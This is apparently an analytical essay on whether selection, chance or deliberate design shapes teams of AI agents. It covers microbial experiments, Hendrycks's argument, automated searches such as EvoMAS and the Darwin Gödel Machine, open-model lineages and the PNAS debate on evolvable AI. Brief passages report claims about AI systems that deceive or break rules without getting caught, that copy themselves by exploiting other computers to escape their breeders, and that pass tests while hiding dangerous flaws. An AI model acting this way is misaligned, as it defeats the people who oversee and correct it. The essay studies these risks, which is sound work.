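Selection among whole communities of microbes is less reliable. In 2000, William Swenson and co-authors reported responses to selection in soil communities selected for plant growth and pond communities selected for acidity. They also selected communities that break down the pollutant 3-chloroaniline. *The effectiveness of artificial microbial community selection* (Yu, Zhang and Zhang, 2023) compared the 3-chloroaniline experiment and 12 others with randomly selected control lines.

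The table below gives their results as ratios. A ratio of 1 means that selected and random lines ended up the same, and a higher ratio means that selection worked in the intended direction. Where the table gives two ratios, there were two experiments.

| Trait | Communities per line | Selected lines | Ratio to random lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development time of a host insect | 3 | 10 | 1.00, 1.02 |
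| Biomass, communities kept apart | 10 | 3 | 0.98, 1.15 |
| Breakdown of 3-chloroaniline | 15 | 4 | 1.00 |
| Leaf greenness of a host plant | 20 | 3 | 1.02, 0.99 |
| Starch digestion | 24 | 1 | 1.64 |
| Carbon dioxide emissions | 30 | 6 | 1.37 |
| Chitin digestion | 30 | 1 | 1.04 |
| Biomass, communities mixed | 30 | 1 | 0.95, 1.08 |
| Breakdown of cycloheximide | 92 | 1 | 9.05 |

On average, the effect was not significantly different from zero. It was larger in experiments with more communities per line, and smaller in those that mixed the successful communities before founding new ones. None of the seven experiments with 20 or fewer communities changed the selected trait by more than 15%, which is discouraging for the view that a few groups are enough. In the smallest experiment, where one of three communities survived each round, selection had almost no effect.

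The large effects are also uncertain. The two largest came from experiments with a single selected line each, so nobody knows whether a second line would have done the same. The cycloheximide experiment had advantages besides its 92 communities. The experimenters let a quarter of them leave successors, never mixed them, and began with samples from 12 environments, which probably gave selection plenty of variation.

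Chance at the founding of a group can also make selection fail. In *Simulations reveal challenges to artificial community selection and possible strategies for success*, Xie, Yuan and Shou (2019) simulated communities of two species, one of which makes a useful product at a cost to its own growth. Choosing the most productive communities failed to raise production because of ordinary pipetting variation. An experimenter who tries to transfer 100 cells may transfer anywhere from 70 to 130, so some new communities started with more cells, or with a better mix of species, and did well for that reason alone. Their offspring didn't inherit these advantages, which lowered h² even though the selected parents were well above average.

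New AI collectives also get such head starts. One may begin with a generous budget or a famous first customer, but a later team that copies its plan inherits neither. If these advantages account for most of the differences in success, even very unequal success will do little to change how collectives are organised.

### A review of 280 studies

In *Abundant empirical evidence of multilevel selection revealed by a bibliometric review*, Marín, Clark and colleagues found 280 studies that they count as empirical support for selection at more than one level, 180 in the laboratory and 100 in the field. To count as support, a study only had to explicitly measure selection at different levels, even if selection among groups proved weaker. In 19 field studies that estimated the strength of selection on both groups and individuals, sometimes selection on groups was stronger and sometimes selection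 on individuals was, and selection at the two levels could act in opposite directions.

The total is weak evidence of how often selection among groups fails. Marín and colleagues expect that journals have published too few negative results, and they excluded 166 papers whose authors called group selection only a possible explanation. Two of Bashey and Lively's three experiments imposing group selection did not find a rapid response, although Marín and colleagues write that such experiments always have. The review also doesn't compare responses by number of groups, so Yu and colleagues' much smaller sample is better evidence on what selection can do with few groups.

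### Hendrycks on competition between developers

The best-known argument that selection among AIs will be strong comes from Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), he argues that AI systems will meet Lewontin's three conditions because there will be many systems that differ from one another, new versions will resemble old ones, and people will adopt some more widely than others. He concludes that selection is certain and only its intensity is in doubt. He expects it to be intense if AIs adapt rapidly, if there are many varied AIs, or if economic or international competition is fierce.

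Hendrycks expects selection to come mainly from competition. Companies that hand over more decisions to AI will be faster and cheaper than those that insist on human oversight, and their rivals will have to follow or lose business. The same pressure will favour agents with looser rules. An agent told "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one told never to break it, so it will sometimes do better. Hendrycks concludes that the most influential AIs will tend to be selfish, meaning that they spread at the expense of others, whether or not they intend to.

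Hendrycks writes mostly about single agents and their relation to humans, but his argument extends naturally to how teams are organised. Fierce competition between developers would make S large, and rapid releases would supply many generations in a short time. Together they could make up for a small number of collectives. *The Darwinian Argument for Worrying About AI* (2023), his magazine version of the argument, points out that fruit flies can evolve noticeably in fewer than ten generations and that AIs could adapt even faster.

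*Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (2023), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, objected that the argument needed an actual model, since evolutionary biology and economics have many. The breeder's equation is a simple one, and it shows a gap in the argument. Intense competition makes success very unequal, but S measures how strongly a particular trait is associated with success. If customers choose the team with the lowest price or the most famous owner, S for checking can be zero even when competition is intense. Unequal success then lowers the effective number without selecting for checking, so more intense competition makes drift faster.

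The number of generations raises a similar difficulty. Hendrycks writes that millions or billions of AI generations could pass within a human lifetime, but these are generations of programs that copy and modify themselves. In the formula for groups, t is the number of times successors replace a whole population of collectives, and each replacement takes much longer. A company could rewrite its agents every night for a year without any collective leaving the market or founding another.

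Hendrycks also recognises that numbers matter. To argue that selection on AI will be weak, he writes, someone would have to show that AIs adapt slowly, that few distinct ones exist and that they hardly compete. Leading AI collectives are already few. He could reply that strong competition makes up for it, and the formula allows this in principle, but only if competition rewards the trait in question. (Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine*, object more generally that some evolutionary processes are less Darwinian than others.)

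His example of web browsers better fits a market with few competitors. Internet Explorer had an enormous advantage because Microsoft required it for some websites and prevented users from removing it. But it was slow, insecure and increasingly incompatible with newer sites, and people abandoned it for browsers such as Google Chrome. Large differences in quality seem to have decided the outcome despite the small number of products. However, this was a single contest with no control line, and it ended with Microsoft copying the winner by building its next browser, Edge, on the same technology as Chrome.

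### From the laboratory to the market

Even the successful experiments depended on conditions that markets rarely provide. Goodnight measured leaf area in every population and applied the same rule in every round. The quail researchers kept temperature, light, feed and crowding nearly constant, and chose which birds would breed. Buyers of AI collectives have different priorities, which change over time, and most compare only a few products before choosing.

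Changing priorities can cancel a response to selection. Suppose in six collective generations out of ten, buyers prefer teams that check their work, perhaps because faulty code has been in the news, and in the other four they prefer faster teams that skip checks. Even if S is always 1 in one direction or the other, it averages only 0.2. With an effective number of five and an h² of 0.5, the wait rises from two generations to 40. In practice it would be longer, because the reversals also add random movement.

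Buyers also seldom see how a team is organised. They see its price and whether its code works, which depend only partly on checking. If the correlation between checking and whatever buyers reward is 0.3, an S of 1 on the reward becomes an S of 0.3 on checking, which lengthens the wait from two generations to 18. Experimenters working with cress did not have this problem because they could measure leaf area directly.

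Experimenters also control inheritance. Most of them founded each new group from a single old one. A customer who combines a lead agent from one product with a code checker from another is mixing groups, which reduced the response to selection in the microbial experiments.

Hendrycks does not think the distinction between artificial and natural selection is useful for AI, because people who choose between AIs are usually doing what competition compels them to do. He may be right, but the laboratory results depended more on how consistent the selection was than on who did it. Natural selection can also be consistent, as it was with the myxoma virus, whose deadliest strains were always at a disadvantage.

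Some demands on AI collectives may be nearly as constant. Hardly any buyer wants a team whose agents overwrite one another's files or never finish a job. A way of organising that regularly causes such failures would do badly with every customer in every year, and selection could remove it within a few generations even if only five collectives competed. Buyers may be less consistent about finer choices, such as whether one agent or three should check the code. It is also unclear whether such choices affect the success of real products at all.

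## The view that products are the wrong thing to count

A 10% advantage that makes little difference among four groups can be almost decisive among 100, so it matters a lot what counts as a group. There are few products, but engineers try many team designs before they sell one, customers rewrite the instructions of the teams they buy, and developers of open models build on one another's work. If one of these larger populations is what evolves, the number of products may hardly matter.

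### Breeding whole teams

Engineers can leave much of the design of a team to a search program, which generates candidate designs, scores them and builds new ones from the best. *EvoMAS* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) searches for whole teams in this way. Each design is a structured text, or configuration, that gives every agent a language model, instructions and tools, and specifies which agents receive its work. Another program runs the team from this text.

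The search starts from a small pool of designs that people have already published, such as one in which agents review one another's answers. For each new task, it goes through four steps:

1. A language model picks a few designs from the pool that look suited to the task and adapts them to it.
2. Each team attempts the task. A language model acting as judge scores the work for qualities such as correctness and completeness, and the program subtracts a penalty for computing and time.
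3. The first model reads the records of these attempts and writes a new design. It either changes one kind of component in a single parent, such as the instructions or the links between agents, or combines two parents. A design with two parents takes all its links from one of them and its agents' models, instructions and tools from both.
4. The new team attempts the task and gets a score. After a few rounds, the best design does the task for real and joins the pool, where it can become a parent in later tasks.

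This meets Lewontin's three conditions at the level of the team. Designs differ, their scores affect which become parents, and new designs keep most of what their parents had.

On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems, the pool grew from three designs to 22. If the search tried three new designs per problem, it tried about 1,500 in total, so very few stayed in the pool. EvoMAS solved 63.8% of the problems, compared with 56.4% for the best single agent and 44.3% for the best human-designed team.

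More computing does not explain the gain. With an older model, EvoMAS solved 42.7% of the problems using 29 million tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes. Running a single agent ten times and picking its best attempt solved 37.8% using 40 million tokens. Picking the best of ten is selection without inheritance, because nothing about the winning attempt carries over to the next problem. Inheritance may not account for the whole gap, though, because EvoMAS also used teams instead of a single agent.

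Much of the success came from the human designs in the pool. On a set of reasoning problems, EvoMAS scored 49.1% after three rounds with its usual pool, but only 33.5% after five rounds with an empty one. With the six non-empty pools that Hu and colleagues tried, evolution improved on the original designs' scores by 1.2 to 7.6 percentage points. Evolution also produced new designs, and some of these teams had links unlike any in the pool and about 70% fewer agents.

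Chance events early in the search seem to have had little effect on the final score. When the researchers shuffled the order of the tasks 11 times, the standard deviation of the results was only 1.1 points. Different team designs may still have reached similar scores.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a better-known search, which evolves single agents. A Gödel machine is a hypothetical program that rewrites itself whenever it can prove the change is an improvement. The 2025 version uses a test instead of a proof.

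The search started with one coding agent and produced one new agent in each of 80 rounds. Each round, the program picked a parent from an archive of earlier agents. The parent read the logs of its own attempts at coding problems, proposed a new feature and added it to a copy of its own code. The new agent joined the archive if it ran and could still edit code. Agents with higher scores were more likely to be picked as parents and agents with many offspring were less likely, but every agent in the archive had some chance.

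The search took about two weeks on SWE-bench Verified and raised the share of problems solved from 20% to 50%. On Polyglot, a set of problems in several programming languages, a separate search raised it from 14.2% to 30.7%. The underlying language model stayed the same, so the improvement came from the code around it. The agent also learned to attempt a problem several times and have another model evaluate the attempts and choose the best, which is close to a collective trait.

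In a comparison run, the newest working agent was always the parent, so there was no selection among older ones. This run did worse than the full version because one bad change held back every later agent. In the full version, two of the best agent's ancestors scored lower than their own parents. This is good evidence that the archive helped, although a control run with parents picked at random from the archive would measure the effect of selection more directly.

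Luck also affects this search. Most agents took a test of 60 problems or fewer. If an agent can solve 40% of problems in general, its score on 60 random ones will typically be off by about six percentage points. A lucky score makes an agent more likely to become a parent, but it doesn't make the offspring any better. The offspring inherit all of the parent's code, including changes that never helped, so a useless feature can spread because it happens to be in a successful agent. Biologists call this hitchhiking. EvoMAS can separate some traits from one another by combining two parents, but the Darwin Gödel Machine gives each new agent only one parent.

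*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by measuring how productive whole clades are, rather than individual agents. A clade is an agent and all its descendants.

### Evolving teams without selecting them

Some systems with "group" or "team" in their names do not select teams. *Group-Evolving Agents* (Weng, Antoniades and colleagues, 2026) calls the group "the fundamental evolutionary unit", but its program ranks single agents by performance and novelty. The top two become parents, share their logs and produce one offspring each. The program never scores the two parents jointly, and their offspring need not stay together. Selection therefore acts on single agents, which also learn from one another.

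The sharing seems to help a lot. After 30 rounds, the best agent solved 71.0% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 56.7% for a version of the Darwin Gödel Machine that produced as many agents without sharing. (Both runs switched to a stronger language model partway through, so evolution does not deserve credit for all of the rise from 20%.)

In *Evolving Agent Teams* (Cao, Mao and colleagues, 2026), whole teams change but do not compete. A supervising agent tried more than 100 team designs to produce one fast program for a graphics chip, studying each team's failures before designing the next. Each team had exactly one successor, so all had the same fitness and the covariance in the Price equation was zero.

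The organisation still changed a great deal. The first agent, working alone, kept abandoning the chip's more difficult instructions, so the supervisor added a "Disciplinarian" to check every change to the code. The program's speed fell from 15% to 6.5% of an expert-written program's, but the team had its first correct version using the difficult instructions. Later teams eventually produced a program 1.2 times as fast as the experts' production version. A search that kept only the fastest program would have discarded the team with the checker. The number of designs tried is therefore a poor measure of selection, because they can all be successive revisions by one designer.

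### Configurations that users copy

A customer who buys a team of agents can often change how it works. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) lists what an agent system can carry forward: the model's parameters, instructions and memory, tools, and the workflow that controls the order of its steps. Users of commercial products can seldom access the parameters, but they can often edit the rest and share it as files.

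Suppose somebody takes a colleague's team of coding agents, adds an agent that checks the code, and shares the new version. If other people copy it more often than the original because its code breaks less, checking spreads by selection, even though every team runs on the same product. The population of such teams could be very large, but it is hard to count because many copies are in companies' private files.

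It may also be hard to say which team descends from which, because users can copy one agent, or one paragraph of instructions, from a team and leave the rest. *EvoTeam* (2026), an automated system, keeps the rules for how agents interact within the team that developed them but makes agents' skills available to other teams. If users did the same, organisation would pass from a team to its successors, and skills would also be copied horizontally, from one existing team to another.

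Some organisation can persist even after a team disbands. *EVOCHAMBER* (2026) assembles a new team for every task from a common pool of agents, so its teams resemble Hamilton's temporary groups. But it also records how well each pair of agents works together on each kind of task, and uses that record to choose later teams. A successful partnership can therefore spread even though each team lasts for only one task.

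### Family trees of open models

Open-weight models leave a much better record of descent. Their developers publish the trained parameters so others can download and modify them. On Hugging Face, the main website for sharing such models, uploaders often name the model they started from. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, used this information to trace descent among 1.86 million models. One IBM model had 146 descendants over five generations. Of its 18 direct offspring, only two had offspring of their own. The longest lines of descent on the site ran to nearly 40 generations.

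By February 2026 the site listed more than 2.5 million models. In *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community*, Wei, Kang and colleagues (2026) built a network of the 685,139 models with usable records of descent. The network had 29,362 separate parts, and the largest held 43.7% of the models. About 61,000 models had no recorded parent. Among the rest, fewer than one in 20 had a recorded descendant, so most lines of descent ended after a single step.

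Wei and colleagues also measured whether developers build on a new model or go back to its parent. For each model that had both a parent and descendants, they looked at the models released in the next 90 days. A score of 1 means developers built only on the newer model, and −1 means they built only on its parent. The average was −0.53, so developers mostly went back to the parent, which makes it harder for improvements to accumulate over many generations.

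Most new derivatives also come from a few companies' models. According to *The ATOM Report* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen accounted for 69% of new derivatives by February 2026, and Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma for about 10% each. The chance that two random new derivatives come from the same company's models is therefore about 0.69² + 0.1² + 0.1², or one half, the same as if two companies each supplied half. Each company's family includes many different models, but a decision by Alibaba could affect most new derivatives at once.

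Much of the change in these families is directional, but that does not make it selection. When a derived model's licence differs from its parent's, it is usually more permissive. Laufer and colleagues call such one-way tendencies "drifts", though in biology drift means random change. They also found that two models with the same parent resemble each other more than either resembles the parent. Random changes would make siblings less like each other than like the parent, so developers must be changing the parent in similar ways.

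Changes of this kind belong to the second term of the Price equation. For example, the documents that describe derived models are about half as long as those of the parent models, and around 30% contain a phrase indicating that software generated them. Short documents can spread because developers use the same tools, even if models with short documents leave no more descendants than models with long ones.

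These family trees also record the ancestry of models rather than teams. Laufer and colleagues measured traits such as licence, language and task, none of which shows whether agents check one another's work. Open models are good evidence that AI systems can form large populations with recorded inheritance, but only indirect evidence about collective traits.

### Breeders and ecosystems

In April 2026 the evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published an article in PNAS about "evolvable AI". They define it, in an abstract reprinted by The Living Library, as AI systems "whose components, learning rules, and deployment conditions can themselves undergo Darwinian evolution". They distinguish a breeder scenario, in which people set the criteria for success and control reproduction, from an ecosystem scenario, in which selection comes from an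 open environment and people gradually lose control. In such an environment, systems that copy themselves tend to evolve cheating, parasitism and deception, which researchers have seen even in very simple digital organisms.

The three authors doubt that breeders can stay in control. Imperfect control over reproduction favours variants that escape it, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. AI developers also select for intelligence, which might make AI systems harder to control, unlike the traits farmers bred for in animals. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a summary from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, reports that the authors want AI reproduction to remain under complete, centralised human control.

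EvoMAS and the Darwin Gödel Machine clearly fit the breeder scenario. People wrote the rules for scoring designs and choosing parents, and the Darwin Gödel Machine's agents can't change those rules. Configurations that users share and open-weight models fall between the breeder and ecosystem scenarios. Nobody sets a common score for them or controls who may copy them, but a person still decides to make nearly every copy. They would come closer to an ecosystem if agents began to choose and copy teams themselves. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, object that the distinction will be difficult to apply without measurable thresholds, and these intermediate cases support their objection.

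Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) point out in *Reply to Boudry*, a response to a critic who thinks the danger is further off, that breeders of complex AI can test only how it behaves, so they may miss rare but catastrophic failures. A search for better teams could therefore favour one that passes every test and still has a dangerous flaw.

### Copies and variants

A popular product might have a million copies running at once, but if they all have the same configuration, they are one heritable variant. *From Firms to Computation* (Harré, 2025) extends the Price equation to organisations that contain AI agents, with one term for selection between groups and others for selection within them. Identical copies add nothing to the between-group term, even if some are more successful than others.

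Copies can still help selection by also making a product's growth a better guide to its quality. If five products each have many customers who choose independently, luck that affects single customers averages out. But copies of one product share an owner, a price and often a supplier, so their fortunes are linked, and all of them may disappear if the owner goes bankrupt. If the success of any two copies has a correlation of ρ, then n copies average out luck only as well as n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.1, a million copies average out luck about as well as ten independent ones.

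Customers' changes create new variants only if later teams inherit them. Suppose a team's memory fills with notes about which agents make mistakes, so the team learns to check those agents' work more carefully. That difference is lost if the customer starts the next team from the original configuration. If the customer also copies the memory, the new team inherits something the old one learned, whereas animals cannot genetically pass on what they learn.

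Selection also requires that an inherited difference affect which variants people copy. If people choose configurations because their authors are famous, checking could spread with a famous author's configuration or disappear with a less famous author's, however many configurations there are.

### Selection inside a search

The case for counting something other than products is strongest for automated searches, where both conditions can hold. A new design inherits its parent's text, and the score directly affects which designs become parents. Suppose a search tests 100 team designs in each round and keeps the best 20 as parents. If scores follow a bell curve, these 20 average about 1.4 standard deviations above the mean. Even if checking has a correlation of only 0.3 with the score, its selection differential is 0.42. With a heritability of 0.5 and 20 equal parents, the effect of selection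 should clearly exceed that of drift after three rounds under the previous view's formula, compared with 18 generations for five products and a selection differential of 0.3.

Three rounds, or 300 designs, would take seven or eight weeks to test at the Darwin Gödel Machine's rate of 80 agents in two weeks. Successors would take far longer to replace a whole market of products several times. A laboratory can also run random control lines of its search, which nobody can do for the market.

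But people decide what the search selects for. EvoMAS subtracts points for the tokens and time a team uses, so an extra checker has to improve the work enough to make up for the lost points. A company that cares more about speed could set a larger penalty and end up with teams that have fewer checks. Selection would be real in both searches, but it could favor more checking in one and less in the other.

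A design that wins a company's search may still fail on the market. A company may test hundreds of designs but put only one in its product, which then competes with a handful of others. The company can also go bankrupt for a reason unrelated to the design, such as a property deal. So team designs could improve steadily within each company's search, while which company's design lasts depends on luck. If the company with the best design fails before anyone copies it, the improvement may be lost.

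## The view that design and copying matter more than selection or chance

On the fourth view, most change in AI collectives comes from design and copying, so asking only about selection and drift leaves out the main cause. For example, a company whose customers complain about broken code can add a checking agent to its team within days, and if rivals notice that this works, they can do the same. Checking then spreads through the market even though no collective has died or left a successor.

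### Why companies hardly evolve

The argument is older than teams of agents. Yudkowsky (2007), in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, answered a prediction that natural selection would never stop, because there will always be limited resources and competitors that pass on their characteristics. Yudkowsky, who is best known for his writing on AI risk, objected that this shows only that there will be some selection, not how much. For selection to build anything complex, he wrote, there must be:

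- things that replicate
- substantial differences in their characteristics
- substantial differences in how much they reproduce
- a lasting correlation between characteristics and reproduction
- accurate inheritance over many generations
- frequent replacement of a large part of the population

All of this must also stay true through many rounds.

Companies compete, spin off new companies and sometimes fail, but a spin-off may not be much like its parent. Much of a company's character comes from its senior people, and a chief executive can't be copied into the new company. If a company's descendants hardly resemble it after four generations, selection can accumulate over four generations at most, because the effects of anything earlier have faded. DNA, by contrast, is copied with only about one error per 100 million bases in each generation. A gene with a 3% advantage needs 768 generations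 to spread, and copying is accurate enough to preserve it for that long. Another gene that depends on it can then arise.

Fading inheritance would also weaken the case for strong selection. In the formula used to compare selection with drift, successors keep all earlier gains. If half of the accumulated gain faded in each generation, the response to a selection differential of 0.3 would level off at twice the gain from a single generation.

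AI collectives can be copied more accurately than companies, because a team's configuration is text that anyone with the file can copy without error. But accurate copying doesn't make up for a short history. Yudkowsky estimated that even if companies had copied themselves as accurately as DNA, they would be at most ten generations into their evolution. AI collectives are much younger than companies.

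He does not deny that incompetent companies go bust, or that the survivors are more competent as a result. But he compares this to the night sky, where we are more likely to see stars that burn for a long time. New stars don't inherit long life from old ones, so no amount of this filtering will produce stars with complicated internal parts that help them burn longer.

### How much design a few bankruptcies can supply

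Yudkowsky compares design with selection by counting bits, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. A company's complex features take hundreds of bits to specify. People design these features, making changes he estimates at a thousand bits each, while selection through bankruptcy adds only a handful of bits.

He doesn't calculate the figure for a handful of groups, but an upper limit is easy to set. Choosing one group out of five supplies at most log₂ 5 ≈ 2.3 bits of information, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question. Suppose one collective in five survives in a market, and people then start five new ones using variations of the survivor's plan. Ten such rounds would supply at most 23 bits. That is enough to pick one design out of nearly ten million (5¹⁰), but English text carries roughly one bit per letter, so 23 bits would specify about four words of an agent's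 instructions.

Real markets will usually fall well short of this limit. If four in five collectives survive a round, the round supplies only 0.3 bits of information, and if they survived by luck, those bits are unrelated to which design was better.

More competitors would help little, because keeping one of 100 collectives supplies 6.6 bits, less than three times the 2.3 bits from keeping one of five. For building up a complex design, having too few rounds is therefore a bigger problem than having too few collectives. An automated search that keeps the best 20 of 100 designs gets as many bits per round as the market that keeps one in five, but it can finish a round in a few weeks.

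### Sorting and cumulative adaptation

One commenter on the post accepted that Yudkowsky's conditions might be necessary for complex structures, but pointed out that selection can have large effects without creating any. Suppose engineers build tiny machines that copy themselves until a separate circuit shuts them off. If one machine passes on a broken circuit, its descendants will keep multiplying after the others stop, which takes one step of selection and no new design.

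Sorting existing variants in this way takes only one round, while cumulative adaptation, like that of the finches' beaks, builds on the results of many. The limit of 23 bits seriously restricts cumulative adaptation among AI collectives but not sorting, because bits measure the amount of design that selection has supplied, not how much difference that design makes. Whether a team checks its code is one bit, and so is whether it asks a person before deleting files. Selection in a market with five collectives could settle either question in one round, but it could never have produced the checking agent's instructions.

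### Foresight and domestication

In *The Selfish Machine?*, a reply to Hendrycks, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions, but they think these conditions are minimal and that very different processes can meet them. They take from Godfrey-Smith the idea that a process can be more or less Darwinian along several dimensions. One is how far success depends on an individual's own features rather than on accident, so a market where luck determines success would be only marginally Darwinian.

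Boudry and Friederich argue that AI development is also far from a typical case of natural selection because people direct it. Engineers can often predict which changes will work, as aircraft designers could once they understood aerodynamics. This lets them make large leaps, such as replacing a whole design, whereas species mostly change in small steps. Companies also borrow from one another's products, which tangles the lines of descent. Boudry and Friederich write that natural selection "loses traction" as companies share more.

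People who hold this view give the most weight to who does the selecting. Biologists commonly call animals domesticated if people control their reproduction. Many breeds of dog are docile because people killed aggressive dogs or kept them from breeding. AI systems are domesticated in this sense, since people decide which ones to develop and release. GPT-5, for example, did not come from GPT-4 competing with other models in the wild. Domesticated AI need not be safe, because an army could breed AI systems to be lethal. Lord, Larson and colleagues (2025), in *A universally applicable definition for domestication*, reject human control as the test. They argue that domestic species have arisen from a wider range of interactions and that no existing definition reliably distinguishes them from other species.

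On this argument, the selection differential among AI collectives depends on what developers, customers and regulators want. Boudry and Friederich's example of a market that favored safety is aviation. Flying became much safer while airlines competed hard, partly because passengers cared about safety, and partly because engineers learned more and governments regulated. After the Lockerbie bombing of 1988, costly legal settlements over Pan Am's security failures contributed to its bankruptcy. An airline with the same failures but no bomb on board would have escaped those settlements, so Pan Am's bankruptcy was partly due to bad luck. A new regulation, by contrast, can change every airline at once without any of them having to fail first.

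### The exchange in PNAS

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry also criticised the domestication argument in their PNAS article on evolvable AI. Boudry quotes and answers their objections in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*. He then condensed his answer into a commentary for PNAS, and the three replied in July 2026.

Their main objection was that AI developers select for intelligence, which could weaken human control, while animal breeders select for traits that don't affect control. Boudry answered that chess computers have improved for decades without becoming harder to control.

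The three authors also objected that Boudry and Friederich assume central control. When anyone can download a model or an agent template, copying is easy, and users, hobbyists and competitors all influence which versions spread. They thought this looked more like ecology than animal husbandry. Boudry replied that selection by many separate people is still breeding. Thousands of people bred medieval crops and dogs without a central programme, often without meaning to. They wanted different things, so many kinds of dog emerged, and he expects the same variety to make it less likely that one type of AI takes over. If he is right, selection on any one trait should also be weak, because the preferences of customers who want careful teams partly offset those of customers who want fast ones.

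They also objected that selection acts at several stages. A company may favour docile systems, while the platforms that use them favour whatever holds people's attention, and markets reward an early release over a safe one. Boudry accepted that this could do harm, as cigarettes do, but attributed the harm to people seeking profit rather than to blind evolution.

In their reply, Müller and colleagues put more weight on precaution. They wrote that regulators should prepare for the worst outcome if experts consider the collapse of society possible. They added that AI systems had already exploited weaknesses in other computers to copy themselves without explicit instructions. Evolution had not produced this ability, but the ability could let AI systems escape their breeders.

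Boudry objected in *What Does AI Want?* that precaution does harm too, since fear of nuclear power led to tens of thousands of early deaths from fossil fuel pollution. He also pointed out that until recently all breeders judged animals by their outward traits, without understanding the genetics behind them. He nevertheless supports a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents.

The two sides disagree mainly about how close the danger is, and agree much more about what drives change. Steels finds the possible speed of AI evolution alarming, and the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research explains that AI systems will be able to inherit acquired traits and improve by design, without waiting for useful mutations. For the same reason, Boudry and Friederich consider AI development a poor match for Darwin's theory.

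### Drexler on what selection acts on

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, goes further in *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* (2025), an essay he later retitled *The Resource Frame*. He writes that selection in machine learning acts on "parameters, architectures, and training procedures" rather than on whole systems that struggle to survive. Developers keep the parameters that reduce errors in training, the architectures that learn efficiently and the procedures that reliably produce useful systems. None of this rewards a system for lasting longer. He adds that many AI systems are loose combinations of specialised models, which start on demand for a brief task and have no lasting identity.

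If he is right, the organisation of AI collectives could change without any selection among them. Suppose a developer trains its model to check other agents' work more carefully. Every team that runs on the new version may check more, whether it was thriving or about to close. In the Price equation, this change falls under the term for differences between parents and successors, and the covariance between checking and fitness can be zero.

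But Drexler's claim describes how developers usually train models and doesn't cover everything that happens to teams of agents. EvoMAS, the automated search for team designs, scores whole teams and builds new ones from the best. Customers also pay for whole products, so a product can disappear even if every model in it is excellent.

### How copying erases differences between rivals

Much like migration in Traulsen and Nowak's model, copying makes groups alike before selection can act on their differences. If the five collectives whose agents check 30%, 40%, 50%, 60% and 70% of their work each move a fifth of the way towards the average every month, they will all check between 48.6% and 51.4% after a year. If only the two that check most then leave successors, and half of their lead over the average is heritable, the average will rise by half a percentage point, compared with 7.5 points without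 copying.

Companies are more likely to imitate the leader than the average. If the other four collectives each close a fifth of their gap with the one that checks 70% each month, the average will rise from 50% to almost 69% within a year. That rise is more than twice what one round of fairly strong selection would achieve, and it doesn't require any collective to fail.

Rival teams of agents already have a lot in common. According to Rijo, agents usually take work from a shared list, mostly under a lead agent. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, point out that FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, both from Google DeepMind, work on the same principle as the Darwin Gödel Machine, which came from other researchers. In all three, AI proposes changes to a program or an agent, the system tests them, and later attempts build on the successful ones.

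Companies can arrive at similar designs without copying each other. Programmers have used evolutionary search since the 1960s, so several groups could have taken the idea from the same older work. A lead agent is an obvious enough idea that several companies could have thought of it independently. In either case, the design would have become common without selection among collectives.

In future, AI systems may do some of the copying themselves. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) compares this to how bacteria can take genes for antibiotic resistance from unrelated bacteria instead of waiting for the right mutation. A language model could similarly work out which abilities it lacks, then find code that provides them.

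Companies are often slow to copy, though. One commenter on Yudkowsky's post wrote that rivals were likely to copy a company's successful idea. Another replied that few American manufacturers had adopted statistical quality control, despite decades of promotion by W. Edwards Deming and others. The first commenter then softened "is likely to" to "conceivably could". Rivals of an AI company also can often see what its product does but not the configuration behind it. They have to guess how the team works, and may leave out the part that mattered.

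Copying doesn't remove chance either. With only five collectives, the most successful one may owe its lead to a generous investor or a famous first customer. Engineers who imitate it will then spread features that did nothing for its success. This is hitchhiking across a whole market, and within months every collective could have the lucky company's design.

Copying can also be seen as a kind of selection. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post cited Eric Beinhocker's book *The Origin of Wealth*, which argues that business plans evolve and companies do not. Similarly, a practice such as checking could reproduce each time a company adopts it. If companies adopt checking because it works, it spreads by selection even when all five collectives survive. Another commenter doubted that people copy business plans accurately enough for this, because people understand the same concept differently. That doubt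 applies to a practice that engineers reconstruct from outside, but much less to a configuration file that they can download.

### Markets still sort what engineers design

Boudry and Friederich concede that Lewontin's conditions don't depend on where variants come from. Engineers may design every team with great foresight, but selection still takes place if customers keep some teams and abandon others because of how they work.

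Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, tested this with populations of 20 agents that all ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their instructions. In each of 25 rounds, every agent got the same difficult sum and earned 100 units of currency for submitting an answer. One market fined agents 500 units for a wrong answer. Another had no fine for mistakes but charged one unit for each output token. When an agent went bankrupt, a language model wrote its replacement's instructions by revising those of one of the five most profitable survivors. Neither this model nor the agents were told what the market rewarded.

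Over ten runs, average accuracy rose from 37% to 94% in the market that penalized mistakes. It fell to 10% in the market that charged for output, because agents that wrote less also calculated badly. Some instructions in that market told the agent to be "a silent calculator". Customers who care only about price could similarly cause AI collectives to stop checking their work, even if no customer objects to the checking.

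In the market that punished mistakes, an average of 0.74 agents went bankrupt each round. That is about 18 over the whole run, too few to replace the population of 20 even once. This fits the idea that sorting can work in a single generation if the differences in success are large. They were very large here, since an agent lost money unless it got at least 80% of its answers right.

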